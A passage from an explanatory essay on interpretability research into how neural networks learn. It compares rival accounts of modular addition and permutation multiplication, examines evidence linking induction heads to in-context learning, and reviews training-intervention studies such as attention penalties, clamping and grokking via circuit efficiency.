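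This is good evidence for a shared template, but it doesn't settle whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a queue and another with a linked list. On that comparison, the template and the lower-level accounts describe the network at different levels and can both be true. The Clock and the Pizza still conflict, because they predict different responses to a change in an embedding. A progress measure based on the template, such as the number of frequencies in use, would behave the same way for both.

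### Multiplying permutations

Researchers have a similar dispute about a harder task, in which a network receives two permutations of five objects and has to output their product. A permutation is a reordering, and five objects have 120 of them. To multiply two permutations, you apply one and then the other. This task and modular addition are both examples of group multiplication.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that networks multiply permutations using representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying permutations. On their account, a network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix of c's inverse and summing the diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations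 and the score is twice the Clock's cosine.

Their main network used two representations. One assigns +1 or −1 to a permutation according to whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, called the standard representation, assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix. Scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' output that held the product of the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

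They also applied restricted and excluded loss to this task, limiting the neurons' output to the 17 directions (16 + 1) their account requires. They found the same three phases as in modular addition. Memorisation ended at around epoch 2,000, and the sudden improvement came between epochs 87,000 and 120,000. They present this as a sign that the method works beyond a single task. When they extended their claim to seven groups, they cited the final values of the two losses as evidence that their algorithm was entirely responsible for performance.

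Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's input from each permutation took only a few values, one for each coset. A coset can be, for example, all the permutations that put object 5 in first place. In their worked example, the neuron adds a number for the left permutation to a number for the right one, each chosen from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The two numbers cancel exactly when the product puts a certain object in a certain place, so the neuron fires only when the product does not put it there. There are 25 combinations of object and place, and together they identify any permutation.

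Stander and colleagues write that Chughtai and colleagues studied exactly the same model, and that it took extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations differed. They conclude that it is very hard to be confident in this kind of research, even on simple tasks. The two accounts agree about the even-or-odd part, because the even permutations form one coset and the odd permutations form the other.

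I think restricted loss could not have separated the two accounts, which are closer than they look. In the standard representation, the score for c is the number of places in which c matches the true product, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that matches in three places scores 2. A network with 25 ideal coset detectors that gave c one vote for each matching place would score every answer exactly 1 higher, which makes no difference to the loss. Apart from a constant, the detectors' signals also lie within the directions that restricted loss keeps, so its curve would fall in the same way under either account.

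### What each side's evidence leaves open

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, think both earlier papers missed part of the structure. They found that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors the network has learned. The standard representation has five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. A neuron's input from a permutation depends on where the permutation sends one of these vectors, so it can take only five values. That would explain why Chughtai and colleagues found representation matrices and Stander and colleagues found cosets in the same kind of network.

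Wu and colleagues also applied Stander and colleagues' interventions to networks trained on addition modulo 53 and got the same results. That group has no useful cosets because 53 is prime, so a coset algorithm is impossible. The interventions therefore provide no evidence for a coset algorithm. But this doesn't affect Stander and colleagues' observation that neurons' inputs take only a few values.

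Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses the mechanism they proposed to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. It ran three times as fast as trying them all, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks trained on permutations of five objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This is a demanding test, because a vague or partly wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee. But their explanation is still unverified or incomplete for more than half of the networks.

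### Measures on which the rivals differ

Restricted loss can't settle either dispute, because the rivals predict much the same curve. They might predict different curves for some other measures:

- **Accuracy by distance.** If a network is learning the Pizza, it should tend to master sums whose inputs are close together on its circles before sums whose inputs are nearly opposite. A network learning the Clock has no reason to follow this order. Researchers could check this on unseen pairs while accuracy is rising.
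- **The double-frequency waves.** In the Pizza's logits, the variance of the second term is 2/9 of the variance of the Clock part, and in the Clock's it is zero. If Zhong and colleagues are right that partner circles form early and then fade, this ratio should start low in a Pizza network and rise towards 2/9.
- **Coset concentration.** Stander and colleagues measure how little a neuron's input varies within each coset, and they plot one neuron's inputs over training. The coset account requires the inputs to settle on a few values, whereas the representation account alone would allow up to 120.

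The last of these could also provide evidence that the finished network can't. If a network began to generalise well before its neurons' inputs settled on a few values, it must have done so without a clean coset mechanism, even if it ended up with one. If the inputs settled first, both accounts would remain possible, because Wu and colleagues' vectors would produce the same pattern.

The rivals' curves also have to differ because of the algorithm, not something that varies with it. For example, the difference Chou and colleagues found between MLPs and transformers could come from the architecture alone. A better comparison would fix the architecture and use an attention rate near Zhong and colleagues' transition, where small changes might determine which algorithm a network learns. Researchers would classify each finished network by its gradients and by interventions on it, then check whether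 the earlier curves had differed between the two groups.

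## Induction heads and the loss bump

Nobody understands a large language model well enough to derive a measure like restricted loss from its mechanism, but researchers can look for a structure and an ability that appear at the same point in training. The best-known case links induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the two appeared together, and proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

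### The two-head circuit

To copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, an induction head relies on a second head in an earlier layer:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token with those records, attends to the position where they match, and raises the logit of the token there.

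Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat. the cat", with each word and the full stop as one token.

| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head | Matches the current token, "cat"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | none | no |
| 2 | cat | "the" | no |
| 3 | sat | "cat" | yes |
| 4 | . | "sat" | no |
| 5 | the | "." | no |
| 6 | cat (current) | "the" | no |

The induction head attends to position 3 and makes "sat" more likely to come next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text.

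One ordinary head can't do this alone. How strongly it attends to "sat" depends only on the information at that position and at the current one, and the position of "sat" contains no information about the preceding "cat" until an earlier head adds it. So a standard one-layer transformer can't form induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues could not identify this circuit from the weights of large models, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, statistics learned from ordinary text don't help. More than one circuit can meet this definition. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a second design, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions, and the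 induction head attends one position after them.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of the first design in two-layer models without MLPs. His group replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and also allowing two-token matches added another 10%. The simple description therefore covers most, but not all, of what the induction head does in these networks.

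### What changed in the window

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once, with 1 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, here the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th.

In models with at least two layers, this difference was under 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there. For the large models, this window was perhaps the first 1% to 2% of training. In the small models the change came slightly earlier, at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. Loss in nats uses the natural logarithm, so a difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

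Induction heads formed abruptly in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there, a short stretch in which loss fell more steeply than just before or after. Everywhere else, loss fell more and more slowly. The one-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The researchers also compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The model became much better at predicting the last part of "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. I find the second result more informative because almost any improvement could have made the model better at predicting a repeated name, but a new tendency to copy would also cause this mistake. This is only one passage, though, as the researchers point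 out.

A scheduled change in training could have caused all of these effects at once. The researchers found no such change that matched the window, and small models trained on a different dataset changed in the same way. The small models' initial learning-rate increase did end at 1.5 billion tokens, inside their window. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump, so the schedule can't be the whole cause.

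### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues then made it easier for a network to do induction and checked whether in-context learning moved too. An attention head computes a vector called a query for the current token and a vector called a key for each position it could attend to, and attends most where the two match. In their "smeared key" models, each head could blend a position's key with the key of the position before it:

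new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here k_j is the key at position j, and the head learns α in training. The function σ converts α to a value between 0 and 1. If that value is 1, the head is ordinary. If it is 0, the key at "sat" is the key for "cat", so a single head can match the current "cat" to it and copy "sat", which lets a one-layer model do induction.

If induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden rise, and deeper models might show it earlier. If induction heads were only one of several major sources, part of the rise might come early and the rest at the original time. The results fitted the first prediction. In-context learning appeared in the one-layer model, where it had been absent, and arrived earlier in the two-layer model. The researchers trained no smeared-key models with more than two layers.

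The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than the coincidence because the researchers changed something specific, although smeared keys also help any other head that needs to know which token came before. Ablations support the same conclusion in small models. In those without MLPs, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training.

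### How the researchers graded their own evidence

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and graded each by the size and type of model. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two appear together | medium | medium | medium |
| Smeared keys | medium | medium | weak |
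| Ablation | strong | medium | none |
| Induction heads that do more abstract tasks | none | none | plausibility |
| Analysis of how the circuit works | weak | none | none |
| Similarity of small and large models | none | none | analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents evidence that induction heads account for *some* in-context learning. Its best evidence is strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones. The paper has no ablations for the large models, where the claim matters most.

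They also listed reasons for caution. The first is that they saved 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one, at steps that doubled each time. In the models with up to 16 layers, the checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window. Two changes that seem simultaneous in those models could be a billion tokens apart. I think "medium" is a generous rating for the coincidence in large models.

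A second worry is that something else might have caused both changes. For example, a network might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow induction heads to form along with many other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative. The one-layer model with smeared keys is evidence against it in small models, because that model improved without a second layer. In large models, other mechanisms that combine heads could still have formed at the same time and accounted for much of the improvement.

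The in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 nats throughout later training in models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but the mechanism behind it may have changed. Models keep getting better at predicting the 50th token, so a further drop in loss of the same size is probably harder to achieve. In some other experiments, in-context learning declines later in training. The researchers said their argument was stronger for the time of the loss bump than for the end of training.

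### Why 34 models don't settle it

Induction heads and the loss bump appear together in dozens of models, which is very unlikely to be chance. But extra models, like extra training runs, can't rule out something present in all of them that causes both changes. The coincidence therefore barely favours induction heads over such a shared cause as the explanation for the bump.

The 34 models that Olsson and colleagues studied also shared training settings that may explain why their induction heads formed at similar times. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that a simple equation using batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified transformer,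 the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the context length. Olsson and colleagues' models all had a context of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per step early in training. If the equation is right, the timing was similar mostly because of those settings, and the 34 models don't amount to 34 independent observations.

### Two measures of in-context learning

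People also use "in-context learning" for a model's ability to do a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Copying can't produce this answer because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. Few-shot accuracy measures this ability. Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference instead because it didn't depend on which tasks they picked.

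They did argue that induction heads might help with such tasks. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition also classified made-up examples, where a month and an animal were labeled 0, a month and a fruit were labeled 1, and so on. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category. This makes the idea plausible, but they didn't ablate the head to test whether the model relied on it.

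Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

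Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven of the models, the top 2% of each kind did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating induction heads can also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

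With this control, they tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks:

- In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as much damage as ablating random heads.
- Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two widened as models grew.
- In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern in models above 345 million parameters. Induction heads mattered more there, although the gap shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head mattered more than random heads. This seems at odds with the results from Olsson and colleagues' small models, but the two studies used different networks and ablation methods.

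Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three 3-billion-parameter models, and their measurements suggest a reason for it. Ablating function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, after which the increase largely levelled off, while the increase from ablating induction heads kept growing with position. The token-loss difference can miss a head that the model relies on throughout the text, because an ablation that raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token leaves the difference unchanged.

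### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and the researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction.

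Few-shot accuracy also began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared. The ablations show that induction heads do not account for few-shot learning in the larger finished models, though the timing alone would have suggested that they did. The timing is still consistent with a weaker claim, that induction heads produced the early improvement and function-vector heads took over later.

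Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures. The first is that heads learn induction, then replace this copying with something more effective. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads do induction and something else at once, and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But then function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, and ablating them did substantial damage. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the first conjecture by removing induction heads during training.

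### Training with less reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar test. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way, then trained another from the same random seed but ignored the loss on any token that an induction head could predict. In "the cat sat. the cat sat", the second "cat" and "sat" would not count, because "the cat" and "cat sat" have already occurred. The second "the" would count, because the full stop before it is the first in the text. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

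The alteration greatly weakened copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, and the altered model with 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% on prefix matching at some point, compared with one in the altered model.

The altered model still learned from examples. Over 34 tasks whose answers can't simply be copied, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples anyway. When the researchers removed such examples, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%, and the two models began to improve at similar times. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered in the altered model.

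The token-loss difference jumped in the ordinary model and got worse in the altered one. When Şahin and colleagues kept only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too. This is direct evidence that the jump mostly measures copying.

This counts against the stepping-stone idea but doesn't refute it, because the altered model could still copy to some extent and had a few weak induction heads. The accuracies are also low in absolute terms. Most of the evidence comes from one run of each kind, although two extra seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Other researchers have intervened more directly by clamping parts of the induction circuit while small networks learn.

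Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite change. They mixed short passages of repeated random tokens into the early training of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, while keeping total computation the same. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance didn't reliably improve. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on tasks like the capital-city example. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer still hurt more than ablating random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. But some of that damage may come from heads that do both jobs, as Yin and Steinhardt's results would suggest.

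I think the coincidence was good evidence that induction heads cause most of the sudden rise in the token-loss difference. Smeared keys and ablations support this in small models, and Şahin and colleagues' experiment supports it in a larger one. The coincidence did not support the broader claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in large models, because the measure that jumped mostly captured copying. That claim needed evidence from tasks that copying can't solve.

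### Where induction heads still matter

Induction heads can still matter in finished models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models on synthetic token sequences whose pattern they must infer from the prompt. With their induction heads ablated, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

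Ablating a single head has less consistent effects. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in three of eight small models but had weak or no significant effects in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage. Models with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context, but the correlation of 0.57 was not statistically significant with only eight models.

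The way a model grows can also change how much it uses these heads. One of Kapl and colleagues' three models started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of its existing layers, and another applied one block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for predicting later tokens. In the model that grew by copying, the 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original network, and ten of the 12 came from two that were already strong before any copying. The training record explains why strong heads recur at regular intervals in that model, which would be puzzling from the finished weights alone.

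The term "induction head" may also cover more than one mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or phrases. Ablating the first kind made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The second kind was responsible for tasks such as translating words, so the paper suggests that these heads may matter more widely for in-context learning. A score based on repeated random tokens mainly picks out the first kind.

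### Abilities that come much later

Some uses of context develop long after the loss bump. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. Each prompt shows three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up words, and the model must supply the fourth. For "big, many wug", the right answer is "wug-or-nak". Copying the ending of the closest example, "big, one", gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the right one, and three were in between.

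Yang and colleagues then followed the checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, blocking attention to different parts of the prompt to see which most influenced the choice between the two answers. At first, the ending in the closest example had the most influence. The requested value ("many") overtook it between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, roughly 300 times as far into training as the end of Olsson and colleagues' window. The model could write the right form unaided only at about 3.6 trillion tokens.

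Copying came first, but this doesn't show that it held the other ability back. In a 360-million-parameter model, the researchers penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until they paid almost no attention to the misleading ending, yet the model still never wrote the right form. The results come from an artificial task, and eleven of the sixteen released checkpoint series never reached the researchers' accuracy criterion. Even so, anyone tracking only the token-loss difference, which hardly moves after the first few billion tokens, would probably have missed this change.

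## Experiments that change training to test a link

Şahin and colleagues weakened copying while a model was training, and the model still learned from examples about as well as usual. Experiments like this, which change the training process instead of the finished network, are called training interventions. They can show whether one structure has to form before another can. Ablating a finished network can't show this because both structures already exist.

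### Two kinds of need

A network might need a structure only to reach its final solution, as an arch needs a wooden frame only until the last stone is in place. Ablating that structure later would wrongly suggest that it had never mattered. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* gives a biological example, in which webbing evolves for gliding before an animal can develop wings.

The two kinds of experiment can therefore agree or disagree:

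| Ablating the structure in the finished network | Preventing it during training | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Damages the ability | Blocks the ability | The network needs the structure, though perhaps for different reasons at each stage |
| Damages the ability | The ability still forms | The ordinary network uses the structure or has adjusted to it, but another route exists |
| Does little | Blocks the ability | The structure was a stepping stone |
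| Does little | The ability still forms | The structure is a by-product or a spare |

### Attention heads that track grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) changed how they trained BERT, a model that learns by guessing words hidden from a text. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another might link "nests" to "builds", the verb it is the object of.

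The researchers measured this with a parse score. For each word, an attention head's prediction is the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. The score is how often the best head for each grammatical relation predicts the right word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct on a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing gives 50%.

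Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads did more damage than removing others. But Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the parse score and either the loss or BLiMP accuracy across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Saphra, one of the researchers, suggests that the seeds may not have varied the heads enough to affect behaviour. That is possible, but the result still does not support the link.

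The training record looked more promising. In three new runs, the parse score jumped at around step 20,000, and loss fell steeply over the next 10,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy jumped just after the parse score levelled off. The initial increase in the learning rate was not the cause, because it had ended at step 10,000. The jumps also remained when the researchers plotted them against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. As with induction heads, though, something else could have caused both changes.

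To test the link, they added a term to the loss:

L = L_BERT + λ × Σ γ(x, y)

Here L_BERT is the ordinary loss, and the sum runs over pairs of words that an automatic parser identified as having a direct grammatical link. γ(x, y) is the strongest attention that any head gives between the two words, summed over both directions. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. In a fourth set of runs, the researchers applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps.

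These are the averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, which each model did after some further training on them.

| Run | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
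| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Promoting the structure made both the parse score and grammatical ability jump earlier. It left the final BLiMP score about the same and made the loss much worse. Suppressing the structure prevented the parse score from jumping and lowered BLiMP accuracy.

Rewarding attention between grammatically linked words moved both jumps together. Biderman and colleagues cite this change in timing as confirmation of the link, and it is the best evidence in the study. The jumps would not have moved together if something else that always happened near step 20,000 had caused them both.

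Chen and colleagues also conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. This is too strong, because suppressing the structure did considerable damage but left much of the ability intact. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed model's BLiMP score was 17 percentage points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary model. At 300,000 steps, the scores were 12 and 25 points above chance, although the standard error on both was 5 points by then. The researchers acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned.

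### Why a short delay helped

With the penalty on, loss began to fall sharply at around step 6,000, well before the ordinary drop, as the model got better at using distant context. Chen and colleagues think using distant context is a rival strategy that the grammar heads normally crowd out, and that briefly suppressing the heads gives it time to develop. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the parse score jumped sooner and further than usual.

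The benefit was small. At 100,000 steps the briefly suppressed model had a loss of 1.75 against 1.77, and by 300,000 steps the two losses were equal. The researchers tried several release times and picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000, so part of the lead may be luck.

The other release times are more informative about the link. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during the transition to the rival strategy. When the researchers lifted it later, the models were free to develop grammar heads but mostly didn't, and the parse score never made its usual jump. The damage to loss, GLUE and BLiMP was still limited, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the heads are necessary.

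### What else the penalty changed

Words with a grammatical link are often next to each other. In the suppressed model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, so the model may have become worse at using local context in general. That alone could lower BLiMP accuracy, since many of the tests depend on nearby words. Chen and colleagues accept that their penalty may have acted on something closely associated with the heads. A control could penalise attention between words that are equally close but have no grammatical link. If BLiMP accuracy fell as much, the experiment would no longer support the grammar heads as the explanation.

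Another weakness of the runs with suppression throughout is that the penalty was still on when the researchers tested the model. It therefore kept the finished network from using the heads as well as keeping them from forming. These runs can't separate needing the heads during training from needing them in the finished network. Only the runs in which the researchers lifted the penalty begin to do so.

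### Holding activations fixed

A penalty discourages a network from forming a structure but doesn't determine what it learns instead. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) controlled the structure more directly by holding chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learned as usual. They call this clamping and took the idea from optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light.

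The networks were small transformers, with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained on sequences of images and labels. Given image A with label 0, image B with label 1, and then image A again, the network had to answer 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so it could not memorise them. Accuracy stayed near 50% while the network guessed between the two labels in the sequence, then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

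The researchers first asked why several induction heads formed. In the finished network, ablating the strongest second-layer head lowered the score by about 1 percentage point, and ablating any other second-layer head made almost no difference. The network scored 98% with the strongest head as the only active second-layer head, and also with all the others active and the strongest ablated. When the researchers trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start, each network still learned the task, but later. The extra heads made learning faster, but the network didn't need them. The heads also seem to have affected one another, because the head that formed second in the full network was among the slowest when it trained alone.

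### Why the change is abrupt

Singh and colleagues then trained networks with a single induction head and divided the circuit into three parts. Part A is the previous-token step in layer 1, part B matches the current image to the earlier one, and part C copies the label to the output. They clamped some parts to perfect behaviour to watch the others form.

| Clamped | Still to learn | Loss curve |
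|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B and C | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| A | B and C | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| C | A and B | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| A and B | C | Smooth decline |
| A and C | B | Close to a smooth decline |

The drop is abrupt when at least two parts have to form together. Clamping the attention pattern in part A, but not the copying that follows it, did not change the curve much.

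Singh and colleagues explain this with a toy model in which a network learns several quantities whose product must match a target. In a version with single numbers, suppose the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and a, b and c all start at 0.1. Gradient descent moves a at a rate of (1 − abc) × bc, which is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, the rate is (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, or 90 times as fast. When all three have to grow, each grows slowly until the others are large, and then they speed one another up, so the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. When only a has to grow, the gap between a and 1 shrinks smoothly.

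This account is more specific than the observation that induction heads form at the same time as the loss bump, and it predicts what should delay the change. Training with more image classes slowed the learning of part B but not part C, while training with more labels slowed part C but not part B. Both adjustments delayed the full network's sudden improvement.

None of these runs isolates part A, so the evidence that it forms smoothly on its own is indirect. The networks were also tiny, and large language models might divide the computation differently.

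### Clamping compared with a progress measure

Progress measures from an ordinary run can give a different result from clamped training. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one a perfect matching step, and recorded the loss. By this measure, copying also appeared abruptly. When matching was clamped to be perfect from the start of training, copying developed smoothly.

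Both results can be right. In an ordinary run, copying develops slowly because it helps little until matching works. The progress measure shows when copying formed in that run. Only the clamped run shows that the other parts were delaying it, because it shows how copying would have formed if matching had been ready.

Clamps also have side effects. The researchers first fixed the first layer's weights to those of a network that had already learned the task. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a run with the same random seed than when they came from a run with a different one. The second layer has to read information from the part of the residual stream where the first layer writes it, and that part depends on the starting weights, so the researchers fixed activations instead. But when they forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning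 became much slower, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. Their clamp on part A also made the task slightly easier, because it kept apart two kinds of information that the network would otherwise have to separate.

### Competition between circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) changed the amount of training data to try to explain grokking, such as the late jump that Nanda and colleagues studied in modular addition.

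They propose that two kinds of circuit compete, one that memorises and one that generalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally large logits with smaller weights, and weight decay favours efficient circuits. Grokking needs three conditions:

1. Both circuits do well on the training data, but only one does well on unseen data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit is slower to learn.

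In a simple simulation with all three conditions, test loss fell late, as it does in grokking. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell. When the two circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell without a delay.

In this theory, which circuit weight decay favours depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the data grow. A generalising circuit already gets new examples right and needs no change. Suppose that memorising takes weights of total size 15 for 1,000 examples and 25 for 3,000, while generalising takes 20 in either case. Weight decay would then favour memorising on the smaller set and generalising on the larger one. The two circuits would be equally efficient at some critical size in between.

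### Predictions made in advance

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, needed larger weights for the same logits as the training set grew. Networks that generalised did not.
- **Ungrokking.** A network that has generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. The researchers trained networks on every possible pair until they got every answer right, then continued with a subset. Below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply to nearly zero.
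- **Weight decay.** The strength of weight decay should not affect how much the network forgets, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and only middling accuracy. At least six of 200 runs clearly did, and one of them reached 83%.

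Ungrokking is the strongest of these results. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed training examples, and the network already answered all the remaining ones correctly. An explanation made to fit ordinary grokking did not have to predict this, and the prediction could easily have been wrong. The researchers also saw ungrokking on other tasks.

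Semi-grokking adds less evidence for the theory, because the theory also allowed networks trained near the critical dataset size to settle entirely on one circuit. Finding no mixtures would therefore not have counted against it. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully, and the researchers suspect that some of the six semi-grokked runs would have done the same with more training.

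The theory's main gap is that it doesn't explain why grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. Varma and colleagues think some other tendency of gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but they didn't test this.

Their results are weak evidence about which generalising mechanism a network has. Clock and Pizza networks both generalise, and the theory applies equally to any generalising mechanism whose efficiency doesn't fall as the training set grows. The theory could help separate the two if one were reliably more efficient, because weight decay should then favour it. However, efficiency varied a good deal between random seeds even among networks that generalised, so the comparison would need many runs.

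### From learning back to the finished network

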